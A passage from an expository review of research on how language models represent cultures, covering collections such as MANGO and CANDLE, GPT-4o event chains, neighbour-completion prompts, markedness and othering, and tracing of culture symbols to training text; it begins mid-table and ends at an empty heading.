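| StereoKG | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Quasimodo | 131,000 | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
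| CANDLE | 60,000 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| MANGO, all | 167,000 | 1.53 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| MANGO, most frequent | 60,000 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.82 |

MANGO's leads over CANDLE are small but all statistically significant. The largest is in linguistic accuracy, which measures whether a sentence is grammatical and makes sense by itself. This may have raised the other scores, since clear sentences are easier to believe than clumsy ones. The statements GPT-3.5 repeated most scored slightly higher than the rest. They may be more accurate, or the raters may have shared the ideas the model had picked up most often.

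None of the three scales measures whether a statement sets its group apart. This omission is strange because the contrasting examples were meant to produce specific statements, and Nguyen and colleagues list specificity among their aims. Their closest test compared chatbot replies written with help from each collection. Raters found the reply with MANGO more specific in 39.7% of cases and the reply with CANDLE more specific in 37.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. So it remains unknown whether asking for contrasts made MANGO's statements more distinctive than CANDLE's.

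About a fifth of the raters said they were not familiar with the cultures in their tasks, and raters were instructed to search the internet in that case. Agreement between raters was again weak, at 0.33 for cultural relevance and 0.29 for stereotype avoidance (1 would be perfect).

### Birthdays in Japan

According to one MANGO statement, people in Japan mark birthdays with "symbolic rituals", traditional ceremonies, special meals and gifts. The claim about rituals and ceremonies is probably wrong, because an ordinary birthday in Japan is more likely to involve a cake and perhaps a meal out. Certain ages do have ceremonies. Families may dress a relative in red for a sixtieth birthday, and they take children to a shrine at the ages of three, five and seven, though they do this in November, whenever the child was born. A generous rater could count these, but the statement doesn't name any ceremony.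 The claim about special meals and gifts is true, but they are part of birthdays in a great many countries.

The prompt may have contributed to this. If the examples all describe differences, a model asked about birthdays is less likely to write that a Japanese birthday is much like a French one. This is a guess, because the statement has no source to check.

To test the statement's effect, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the next line for a Japanese character whose Tunisian friend was celebrating a birthday in Tokyo. With the statement in its prompt, the model had him suggest praying at a shrine and drawing a paper fortune, as "Japanese birthday traditions". Visitors to shrines draw these fortunes all year, especially at New Year. All three raters found this reply more specific than the one written without the statement and preferred it overall. People who don't know a country well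 can easily rate an invented custom as specific, so a specificity rating is worth little unless someone also checks that the custom exists.

### What the counts show

MANGO covers about 11,000 groups, compared with fewer than 400 in CANDLE. The number of statements per group varies widely. The table lists the groups with the most statements in each of four categories.

| Countries | Regions | Religions | Ethnic groups |
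|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 9,097 | Western countries: 5,788 | Christianity: 142 | Amazonian tribes: 143 |
| Japan: 4,597 | Eastern countries: 1,849 | Islamic countries: 121 | Inuit communities: 101 |
| India: 3,670 | Middle Eastern countries: 1,059 | Hinduism: 106 | Maori culture: 73 |

The United States has two and a half times as many statements as India, although India has about four times as many people. Christianity has one fewer statement than "Amazonian tribes".

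These numbers partly reflect GPT-3.5's habits. The prompts that named a group treated all groups alike and produced only about 11 statements per group on average, so nearly all of the 9,097 statements about the United States must come from prompts that let the model choose the group. Some of them are there because the United States is a convenient contrast. For example, when the prompt named Japan, the answer about tipping also added a statement about America. Much of the total for "Western countries" probably comes from similar contrasts. The human-written examples may have encouraged this, since the one about cars mentions the US and Germany.

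The counts don't measure how much information GPT-3.5 had about each group. A model that mentions India less often might still produce many statements about India if someone asked it thousands of questions about the country. The counts also don't show how many of the 9,097 statements are correct or specific to the United States. To find the coverage gaps, researchers would need ratings for each group, and 300 rated statements are far too few to cover 11,000 groups.

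For religions, the low counts are more a result of the method. CANDLE has 3,026 clusters on the rituals of its 14 religions. MANGO is nearly three times the size, but even if it had as many statements about each of those religions as it has about Christianity, the total would be under 2,000 across all subjects. GPT-3.5 may have listed some religious customs under countries, such as a Hindu wedding under India. Most of the concepts in the prompts were also everyday objects and activities, and a question about cars or chopsticks tends to lead to an answer about places.

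Collections of general facts from later models are similarly lopsided. To build them, a program asks a model for facts about one thing, then about the things named in the answer, and so on, so the researchers don't decide in advance what to ask about. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) applied this method to GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. Among the nationalities in that collection, American appears 119,000 times, British 35,000, Japanese 11,000, Indian 7,000 and Chinese 3,000. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a larger collection of 100 million facts from GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that the United States was over-represented there too. These facts are mostly about things like people, films and companies, so they show which countries a model mentions, not how well it describes their customs.

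### Chains of events from GPT-4o

Tonga and colleagues object that collections like MANGO break a culture into isolated facts. An Indonesian wedding, for example, follows a sequence from the proposal to the ceremony, which a single sentence about the bride's clothes doesn't capture. They therefore had GPT-4o write statements of the form "if this happens, then that follows" and joined them into chains. They call the resulting network of linked actions a Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph.

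Each link describes one of five things: what the person is likely to do next, what they need to do first, how the action affects them, what other people are likely to do next, or how the action affects those other people. Tonga and colleagues chose five countries (China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan) and 65 subjects, from breakfast to mourners' clothes. For each, they asked GPT-4o for as many if-then statements as possible. They then had it fill in the steps between two actions and add what might come afterwards, and repeated this three times. When a new action closely resembled one already in the network, the software merged the two.

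In one chain about breakfast in Indonesia, someone looking for breakfast has lontong (compressed rice cakes), chooses a traditional side dish, finds soto ayam (chicken soup), and then orders breakfast from a warung (a small food stall). The details are Indonesian, but the order is a little odd, since most people would find the stall before they found the soup.

The full set has 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Indonesian. Tonga and colleagues recruited two raters for each country, all native speakers who had lived there for at least ten years and whose parents were both from there. For each country and language, the raters judged every statement in 50 chains, a total of 220 to 451 statements.

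### Correct, but true of anywhere

The raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each statement. For correctness, they judged whether both actions make sense and whether the link between them is right. For cultural relevance, they judged whether the statement is specific to the country rather than universal or shared by many cultures. MANGO also has a measure called cultural relevance, but the meaning here is close to distinctiveness, so it appears in the table as "specific".

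| Country and language | Correct (%) | Specific (%) | Correct but not specific, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, English | 96.6 | 40.0 | 56.6 |
| China, English | 86.9 | 80.8 | 6.1 |
| China, Chinese | 85.2 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| Egypt, English | 89.2 | 56.9 | 32.3 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 82.8 | 13.4 | 69.4 |
| Japan, English | 88.3 | 72.7 | 15.6 |
| Japan, Japanese | 83.4 | 55.9 | 27.5 |
| Indonesia, English | 81.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
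| Indonesia, Indonesian | 70.7 | 42.1 | 28.6 |

The last column is the first percentage minus the second. For England, 96.6% of the judgments were "correct" and 40.0% were "specific", so at least 56.6% were "correct" but not "specific". The share is higher if some of the specific statements were wrong. More than half of what GPT-4o wrote about England in English was therefore correct but equally true elsewhere, as was more than two thirds of what it wrote about Egypt in Arabic.

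The method itself causes some of these generic statements. To illustrate one type of link, Tonga and colleagues write that someone who buys groceries will want to cook, which is true in England and everywhere else. Breaking a custom into small steps creates many links like this. The step from rice cakes to choosing a side dish is not very specific to Indonesia, even if the dishes at either end are. Unlike the MANGO prompts, these prompts asked for "cultural habits and practices" and did not ask how the country differs from others. Some of the subjects, such as punctuality and when people shower, are also unlikely to yield much that is unique to one country.

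For each country except England, Tonga and colleagues also had two native speakers look for stereotypes in 30 statements about weddings and death in each language. In most cases they found few or none. The highest share was 20%, for the statements in Japanese, compared with 8.3% for the English statements about Japan. GPT-4o often wrote "might" or "will likely", which made its statements less sweeping.

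### Does English hold more of the knowledge?

For China, Egypt and Japan, the English statements were more often correct and more often specific than those in the local languages. Tonga and colleagues had expected better results in the local languages. They conclude that GPT-4o represents cultural commonsense most effectively in English, and suggest that it had too little training text in the other languages. The correctness scores fit this explanation, since English leads by 2 to 10 percentage points for all four countries. It is harder to explain the much bigger gaps in specificity this way, which are 17 points for Japan, 22 for China and 44 for Egypt.

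England scored 40.0% for specificity, half of China's score in English. The amount of training text doesn't seem to explain this, since GPT-4o presumably saw more English than any other language. Part of the reason may be that many English customs are also Scottish, Australian or American.

Another possibility is that English text about China is largely written for outsiders, so its writers focus on what those readers would find different. People writing in Chinese about their own breakfast can leave out most of the details. GPT-4o's answers about China would then be more distinctive in English because they reflect an outsider's view, not because the model has better knowledge in English. This would also explain England's low score, since English people write for each other in English. It doesn't explain why Indonesia scored only 40.0% in English. No experiment here tests whether an outsider's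 view or better knowledge accounts for the difference.

The prompt language could affect the results for Egypt, because Arabic is the main language of some twenty countries and a prompt in Arabic may lead to customs that most of them share. An Egyptian rater who follows the instructions would have to mark such a custom as not specific to Egypt, even if it is distinctly Arab. Tonga and colleagues also gave the statements to smaller models to help them answer a quiz about 13 Arab countries. The models did about as well with the Arabic statements as with the English ones, or slightly better, which would be surprising if the Arabic statements had almost no cultural content.

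The raters may also have read the two languages differently. The word "warung" stands out as Indonesian in an English sentence, but in an Indonesian sentence it is just the word for a place to eat, and someone who has eaten at one all their life might not think of it as specific to Indonesia. The same two people rated both versions for each country, so a generally strict rater can't explain the gap, but a rater who is stricter in one language could. With only two raters per country, one such person would make a large difference. Tonga and colleagues report how well the raters agreed in a later test with short stories, but not for these statements. Indonesia doesn't fit this explanation well either, because its raters gave the two versions nearly the same score for specificity.

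The 65 subjects may partly explain why Indonesia is different. Tonga and colleagues adapted them from a set of questions about Indonesian provinces, and native speakers then translated them for the other countries, so the subjects may work better in Indonesian. GPT-4o also wrote almost as many statements about Indonesia in Indonesian (6,300) as in English (6,905), but far fewer about Japan in Japanese (2,629) than in English (7,565). This suggests that the Japanese prompts worked less well in general, regardless of what the model knew about Japan.

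The statements in a chain are also about the same subject, so 393 statements from 50 chains carry much less information than 393 separate ones. Since 50 chains can't cover all 65 subjects, one sample might include more weddings and the other more bus rides, which would make the first look more specific. The 2-point difference for Indonesia therefore isn't evidence of a real difference. The 44-point difference for Egypt is too large to be chance alone, but the differences for China and Japan are less certain.

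The raters also judged whether each chain as a whole was logical, and for Japan the Japanese chains did better than the English ones, with 63.9% passing compared with 42.9%. The English chains about Japan averaged 18 steps and the Japanese ones four, so the English chains had many more opportunities for error. However, the English chains about Egypt were almost as long, and 96.1% of them passed.

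### The language and the country's name

Tonga and colleagues named the country in every prompt. This matters because a country's name and the prompt's language are separate clues, and other researchers have varied them independently.

In *MAKIEval*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, write short texts in 13 languages. A typical prompt asked for about 50 words on a person having dinner. Some prompts named a country, some gave the person a name popular in a particular country, and some gave no hint. Software then picked out concrete cultural items, such as dishes, garments and books, and used Wikidata, a public database, to find where each comes from. Specificity is the share of these items that belong to the right country, so it doesn't depend on raters' judgments of what is special.

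With no hint except the language, a Llama model from Meta often chose items from the matching country, such as Turkish ones for a prompt in Turkish. Naming the country usually raised specificity further, and the gain was largest in English for nearly all countries and models. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are more sensitive to cultural clues in English. A simpler explanation might be that the English score has further to rise, though it need not end up highest, because a prompt in Turkish already suggests Turkey, while a prompt in English about a person having dinner does not.

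Prompts in the local language produced more variety, with an average of 26.5 different items compared with 23.6, although there were many exceptions. Answers can be specific to a country without being varied. In one result, 499 of 500 texts named *To Kill a Mockingbird* when the prompt, in English, asked for a text about books and an American. The novel is specific to the United States, but naming it almost every time does not help a reader who wants to know what Americans read.

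Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give an example with pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the fact, but asking in Japanese wasn't enough to elicit it. They also compared questions in English that included a line such as "I live in Turkey" with the same questions in the local language without that line. Across seven models and four languages, the models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the English questions that named the country.

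This comparison changes the language and the country's name together, so it can't show that English is the better language. It does show that naming the country can make up for not using the local language. But naming the country had a downside in longer texts. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions each of 24 short stories, with and without the country named. The stories were more alike when the country was named, and a language model acting as judge rated them more stereotyped. GPT-4o's loss of variety was small enough that it could be chance.

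### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Tonga and colleagues' comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several later studies compare prompt languages on newer models, and their results mostly favour the local language, but they don't measure how specific the descriptions are.

In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,610 difficult questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 44.5% correctly in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. But the researchers deliberately didn't name the country in the questions, and the language is often the best clue to it. Translation removes that clue, so a model that knew the same facts in both languages would still do worse in English.

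For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 questions on sensitive matters such as religion, family and modesty. Arabic speakers then rated the cultural appropriateness of answers from six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. Asking the same questions in English lowered the scores of every model but one. Appropriateness is about values and tone, though, so an answer can respect Arab norms without including any details about an Arab country.

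Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, come closest to testing whether a model can distinguish what belongs to one culture and not to another. They took statements that are each recognised as a stereotype somewhere, and asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise them. Prompts in Dutch or Chinese mostly worked better than prompts in English. The models answered yes far too often. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, correctly rejected only 13% of the stereotypes that Americans don't recognise. It rejected 17% with a Dutch prompt and 8% with a Chinese one. Dutch is hardly a richer source than English on what Americans believe, so the improvement with Dutch probably doesn't come from local knowledge stored in the local language.

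The effect may also depend on the subject. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers from Anthropic's Claude in six languages. Claude used different analogies unprompted, such as throwing darts in German and tasting wine in Romanian. For one question, only the German answer gave the number of a national crisis line. Claude's cultural knowledge appeared less reliably when the subject was ceremonies and rituals.

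## Describing a neighbour from each of 110 countries and regions

Researchers got the statements in MANGO and the event chains from GPT-4o by asking a model about a culture. In a story or an email, a culture more often comes up in passing. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) imitated this by having language models complete sentences about an imaginary neighbour. They wanted to know how many different things a model names for each culture, and whether it writes about some cultures as normal and others as unusual.

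The study used three models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 13B, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI. Newer models have replaced all three, so these results don't show how current models behave.

### The prompts

In one prompt, Li and colleagues tell the model to describe its neighbour's food and have it complete the text "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". Similar prompts cover clothing, favourite music, a musical instrument, an exercise routine, a favourite show or film, and a picture and a statue on the neighbour's front door. They included the picture and the statue to elicit items that fit none of the other topics, such as animals, religious symbols and historical figures.

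Each model completed each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1. With 110 countries and regions and eight topics, that makes 88,000 completions per model. The list of countries comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Li and colleagues group the countries into larger regions, and some of the labels are rough. "African-Islamic", for example, covers Egypt and Morocco but also Zambia and Rwanda, where most people are Christian.

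The versions of Llama 2 and Mistral in the experiment had no instruction tuning, so they only continued text. Li and colleagues also tried the tuned versions, but their safeguards prevented any valid answer. GPT-4 is instruction-tuned and far larger, so the experiment can't show whether tuning or size made its answers different.

### From an answer to a culture symbol

A culture symbol is a concrete item, such as a dish or garment, that a model names when writing about a culture. Li and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4 pick out the symbols in each completed sentence. They discarded generic phrases, such as "traditional Albanian music", but kept songs by a named singer.

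For Llama 2 and Mistral, a second step assigns each symbol to countries. For couscous, software writes 110 versions of a short text in which the neighbour likes to eat couscous and is probably Algerian, or Finnish, or Peruvian, and so on. The model that named the dish computes the probability of each version. The results are then converted into 110 shares that add up to 1, using a formula like the one that turns scores into next-word probabilities.

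The average share is 1/110, or about 0.9%. Couscous counts as an Algerian symbol if Algeria's share is above this average and the model has mentioned couscous when describing an Algerian neighbour. If Finland's share is 0.2%, couscous doesn't count as a Finnish symbol, even if the model mentioned it when describing a Finnish neighbour's dinner.

One symbol can belong to many countries. Mistral's associations made swimming a symbol of 46 nationalities, and qi gong, a Chinese form of exercise, a symbol of Chinese, Taiwanese, Macanese, Malaysian, Singaporean and Austrian neighbours. The Austrian link is presumably a mistake, but Li and colleagues didn't correct such cases because they wanted to record what the model associates with a country, right or wrong.

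Li and colleagues treated the three models differently. Mistral ranked the same few nationalities high whatever the dish, so they adjusted its probabilities using a sentence in which the neighbour eats "all kinds of food". They did not adjust Llama 2's probabilities. They had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they skipped the second step and counted every item GPT-4 named for a country as that country's symbol.

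### Three answers about an Algerian dinner

Li and colleagues noticed that the models didn't only name different foods for different countries. They also phrased the answers differently.

| Completion | Marker |
|---|---|
| couscous and Merguez sausages | none |
| traditional Algerian cuisine | "traditional" and the culture's name |
| harira (a rich lentil soup) | an explanation in brackets |

A marker is wording that presents a culture as unusual. The first answer has none, since it names two foods as if the reader knew them. The second names no food. It is almost certainly true but generic, since changing the phrase to "traditional Peruvian cuisine" would make it fit a Peruvian just as well. The third is specific, and its explanation helps anyone who has never eaten harira, though an Algerian reader wouldn't need it.

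Li and colleagues counted the answers that contain "traditional" or the culture's name, and separately those that contain brackets. For clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's answers about African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries included "traditional" or the culture's name. For Llama 2, the share reached about 30%. Answers about favourite music had the most of these markers, and answers about instruments and exercise had the fewest. Vocabulary may partly explain this, because "traditional Algerian music" is an ordinary name for a kind of music, while an instrument usually has its own name.

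In Mistral's answers, Latin American countries had as few markers as English-speaking and Nordic ones, while the Baltic countries and Eastern Europe had more, so the split isn't simply between the West and everyone else. East Asia was among the regions with more markers overall but had few explanations in brackets, probably because English speakers already know what sushi and kimonos are, so a writer can call them traditional without explaining them.

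Li and colleagues also counted markers when the prompt gave no nationality. GPT-4 used "traditional" or a culture's name in 10 of 100 responses about dinner, and no other count for any model or topic exceeded 3 in 100. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because the markers include culture names, and a model is much more likely to write "Algerian" if the prompt contains the word. Counting "traditional" separately would have been more informative.

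### Markedness and othering

These counts are based on markedness, an idea from linguistics. English adds an "s" to form most plurals, so "dogs" is marked and "dog" is unmarked. Later scholars extended the idea to social groups. For example, American writers often label a character as Black or Asian but don't mention a white character's race, which makes white the default.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) applied this to language models in *Marked Personas*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions of imaginary people, and looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for the unmarked group, which was white people for race and men for gender. In one of GPT-4's descriptions, an Asian woman's eyes hold "the stories and secrets of my ancestry", while a white man is described as having pale skin that sometimes reddens in the sun. Neither description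 is insulting, but only the woman's ties her appearance to her ancestry. Li and colleagues instead chose their markers in advance, so their counts are easy to check but miss other wording with the same effect, such as "exotic" or "colourful".

They interpret the markers as othering, which means contrasting one's own group with another by picking out traits that only one of them has. Calling Algerian food traditional suggests that food elsewhere is modern. Adding an explanation in brackets treats the reader as someone from elsewhere.

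Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, describes a similar pattern using the anthropologist Johannes Fabian's idea that writers place other peoples in an earlier time, as if they were still on the way to a modernity the West has reached. Shahid's scores for GPT-4 and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, are weak evidence because one AI model assigned them and no independent human raters checked them. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a simpler test of the association. When models rated the music of different countries, Western countries scored higher on almost everything except tradition, for which countries such as India tended to score higher.

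"Traditional" can be the right word, as it is for a kimono, but the prompt asked what the neighbour is probably wearing. On an ordinary day, most people in Tokyo or Algiers probably wear trousers and a shirt. GPT-3 had written that Chinese people like jeans, which is accurate but generic. GPT-4's answers tended instead towards clothes that distinguish a country but that many people there keep for special occasions.

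### What a list of facts hides

Nguyen and colleagues had asked GPT-3 for 20 short sentences about a country's food. Li and colleagues argue that such lists can't reveal this kind of bias. In a list of facts about Algerian food, the word "traditional" hardly stands out, because an article for foreigners would use it too. There is also no neutral list to compare it with, because a request for facts about a country's food has to specify the country. A sentence about a neighbour still makes sense without the nationality, so researchers can remove the nationality and see what changes.

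They also point out that a model may have learned facts about a culture and not use them when it writes, as happened with GPT-3 and Vietnamese iced coffee. A model's story might also include items from another culture, which a list of facts wouldn't show.

The neighbour prompts are not quite neutral either. People seldom mention a neighbour's nationality unless the neighbour is a foreigner, so "My neighbor is Algerian" suggests a speaker outside Algeria, who may well need harira explained. Stating the nationality just before the question also implies that it matters to the answer. A person completing the same sentence might write "traditional Algerian food" too, and Li and colleagues didn't test any people. However, this objection should apply equally to a Canadian neighbour, for whom the models used far fewer markers. The wording is therefore a better explanation for the presence of markers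 than for the differences between countries.

### How many symbols each country gets

Li and colleagues measured diversity as the number of different symbols for a country on a topic, and treated it as a sign of how much usable knowledge a model contains. They found large differences between regions for every topic and model. Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East stood out for Llama 2, and the Baltic countries for Mistral.

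A high count doesn't necessarily mean good knowledge. Nobody checked whether the symbols were correct, so a model that guessed wildly about Tajik dinners could get a higher count than one that gave the same five correct dishes every time. Differences in wording can also inflate the count, because "Ariana Grande" and "songs by Ariana Grande" are both valid symbols.

In a smaller test of variety within countries, Li and colleagues gave the neighbour an age or a gender for 12 countries, one from each region. When Llama 2 wrote about a 17-year-old's dinner, 54% of the country's earlier dishes came up again, and only about 3% of the dishes were new. For a 70-year-old, the figures were 55% and 3%. Adding an age therefore reduced the range of dishes and introduced few new ones. Some of the reduction could be chance, since even an identical prompt wouldn't bring back every rare dish. Music varied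 more, with 19% new symbols for the 17-year-old and 8% for the 70-year-old.

### Does more text mean more symbols?

The differences between countries may arise because models have read more about some than others. Li and colleagues couldn't test this directly because the developers of the three models hadn't published their training text, so they used RedPajama, an open collection made to resemble the text Meta used to train Llama. They counted the documents that contain both a nationality and a word connected with the topic, and compared the counts with the number of symbols.

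The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of countries and checks whether the country with more documents also has more symbols:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The 110 countries form 5,995 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.33 means that the two rankings put about two thirds of these pairs in the same order.

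| Topic | Mistral | Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise routine | +0.35 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Food | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Clothing | +0.31 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Picture on the door | +0.20 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Statue on the door | +0.13 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Favourite music | +0.10 | −0.26 | +0.03 |
| Musical instrument | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Favourite show or film | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.32 |

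Seventeen of the 24 values are negative, though they should be positive if more text gave a model more symbols. Li and colleagues describe the relationship as moderate to strong for most topics, but only eight values reach their own threshold of 0.26 in either direction, and five of those are negative. The value for food is +0.33 for Mistral but −0.09 for Llama 2. With this many countries, chance alone would produce a value beyond about ±0.13 only once in 20 tries, so Mistral's result for food is probably not due to chance, while Llama 2's is consistent with no relationship.

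Li and colleagues suggest that the change of sign may come from how they counted the symbols. Mistral is the only model whose probabilities they adjusted, and the only one with mostly positive values.

The negative values could also be real. If a model has read about one American novel thousands of times, that novel may crowd out all the others, as *To Kill a Mockingbird* did when Zhao and colleagues asked for texts about Americans and books. For a country the model has rarely read about, no single answer dominates, so its guesses may vary more.

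The document counts are also crude. The keywords for food include "menu" and those for clothing include "suit", so a page about a French company with a navigation menu could count as one about French food, and a report on an American lawsuit as one about American clothing. Li and colleagues found that the counts rank nationalities in almost the same order as how often each nationality appears. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how much text there is on what people eat or wear.

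Li and colleagues describe their conclusions about the training text as conjecture and recommend repeating the analysis on OLMo, a model whose makers have published all its training text. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) later traced symbols generated in response to similar neighbour prompts back to a model's training text.

### A neighbour with no nationality

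Li and colleagues ran the same prompts without the sentence about nationality to find the default culture, the one a model's answers reflect when the prompt names none. They counted how many of each country's symbols also appeared in these answers. Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries had the most overlap in answers about musical instruments from both GPT-4 and Mistral.

A high overlap can come from generic answers about a country, so it doesn't have to mean that the models pictured a Western neighbour when no nationality was given. Suppose a model says that the neighbour with no nationality plays the guitar or the piano. Norway's overlap will be high if the model says the same about a Norwegian neighbour, and lower if it mentions the Hardanger fiddle, a Norwegian folk instrument. Both explanations could be true, since a model that treats Norwegians as ordinary people has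 less reason to mention the fiddle, but the overlap alone can't distinguish between them.

The prompts were also all in English, which could suggest an English-speaking country. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts in Chinese shift the default towards East Asia instead of removing it.

### Markers and variety in later models

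No published study seems to have run the neighbour prompts on a model from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have looked for markedness in other kinds of writing. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five models write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the interviews set in the United States, 42% in China, 57% in Mexico and 73% in Papua New Guinea. The other four models showed a similar gap. Tradition was a main topic in the interviews for most countries, but not for the United States. The test included no interviews in Britain or France, so it can't show whether the models take an American point of view or a more broadly Western one.

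Naming the group in the prompt seems to cause some of the markers. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for marked words on Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, using American categories of race and gender. Self-descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic people had more marked words and less variety than those of other ethnic groups. The models relied less on stereotypes when the prompt gave a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman", or supplied the details in an interview format. A neighbour with an Algerian name might therefore get fewer markers than one the prompt calls Algerian.

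The most recent evidence comes from image generators, which often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before they draw. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these rewritten prompts from three systems, two of them in spring 2026. The original prompts described 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with and without naming a country. They measured markedness as how much the meaning of the rewritten prompt changes when the original names a country, with 0 meaning no change. The United States had the lowest scores, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and Britain had the next lowest. Finland had one of the highest, at up to 0.47.

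In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the Nordic countries had few markers. But the measures differ, and a rewritten prompt about a Finnish office can be full of snow and birch trees without containing the word "traditional". For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of ten typical words, such as "snow" or "chalet", whatever the scene. Language may explain some of the differences, because Urman and colleagues wrote the Finnish prompts in Finnish and compared the results with an English baseline. It can't explain all of them, because Germany, with prompts in German, came closer to the baseline than Australia and India did with prompts in English.

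In stories, GPT-4o mini portrayed Americans as well as people from other countries as traditional. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had the model write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In a typical American story, a woman leaves the big city for her small home town, organises a community event and revives the town's pride in its heritage. Stories for other countries differed mainly in their symbols. A Ghanaian story has almost the same plot, with a festival and traditional dances in place of the community event, and Norwegian stories add forest spirits.

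Newer models don't reliably name a wider range of things. In the 50-word texts that Zhao and colleagues collected, the small Llama 3 model named the most distinct items per topic, about 37 on average. DeepSeek-V3, which is many times larger, named the fewest, about 15. Larger models usually know more, so this is another reason to doubt that the number of symbols measures knowledge.

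## Tracing generic food and clothing to the training text

Huihan Li and colleagues couldn't search the training text of the models in their neighbour study. Li, Arnav Goel and others then studied a model whose whole training text is public. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* traces the foods and clothes that the model named for each country back to documents in that text.

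The model is OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2024, so its results are historical and don't describe current chatbots. Li, Goel and colleagues gave it the neighbour prompts about dinner and clothing for the same 110 countries and regions, and collected 300 answers per country on each topic. Another model picked out the culture symbols in those answers and found 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.

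### From documents to a z-score

The method is called MEMOED, short for "memorization from pretraining document". It takes one symbol and one country at a time, such as miso soup and Japan.

1. Software finds every training document that contains both the symbol and the name of the country or nationality.
2. For each document, it compares mentions of the country with mentions of all other countries: signal-to-noise ratio = log₂(mentions of this country / mentions of other countries). A document with six mentions of Japan and three of other countries scores log₂(6/3) = 1. Equal numbers give 0, and half as many mentions of Japan as of other countries give −1.
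3. It keeps the documents in which the symbol and the country are close enough together. If the ratio is 0 or more, they can be up to 2,048 tokens apart, the longest stretch of text that OLMo-7B takes in at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, they must be within two sentences of each other. Documents below −1 don't count.
4. It divides the number of documents kept by the number of all documents that mention the symbol. The result is the contribution score.

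A contribution score means little by itself, so the last step compares the scores of all the countries for which the model named the symbol. A country's z-score is the number of standard deviations between its score and the average. If it is at least 2.6, the symbol counts as memorised for that country.

In a made-up example, 1,000 documents mention miso soup and the model names it for 12 countries. The software keeps 400 documents for Japan, 100 for South Korea and 10 for each of the other ten countries.

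| | Contribution score | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.40 | (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.108 = 3.2 |
| South Korea | 0.10 | (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.108 = 0.5 |
| Each of the other ten | 0.01 | (0.01 − 0.05) / 0.108 = −0.4 |

The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.108, so miso soup is a memorised symbol of Japan only.

Now suppose Japan and South Korea share a dish equally, with 250 documents each. The average stays at 0.05, but both countries get a z-score of 2.2, so the dish counts as memorised for neither. Two countries that share a symbol equally can reach the 2.6 threshold only if the model named it for about 16 countries or more. MEMOED therefore puts shared customs at a disadvantage, as CANDLE's distinctiveness score does. A symbol named for six or seven countries can also never count as memorised, because the highest possible z-score among n numbers is √(n − 1), which is 2.4 for seven.

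When the model named a symbol for five countries or fewer, Li, Goel and colleagues used a rule that was much easier to meet. They assigned the symbol to the country with the highest contribution score if that score was above 1/110. In the example, 10 documents out of 1,000 would be enough.

As a check on the results, 257 people living in the United States, each born in one of eight countries, judged whether each symbol was emblematic of their birth country. Their agreement with MEMOED was good for clothing (0.845 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and weaker for food (0.670). Some of the disagreements make sense. For example, MEMOED links business suits to Japan and Western-style bridal gowns to India, and people there do wear them, but few would call them emblems of the country.

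### Four kinds of association

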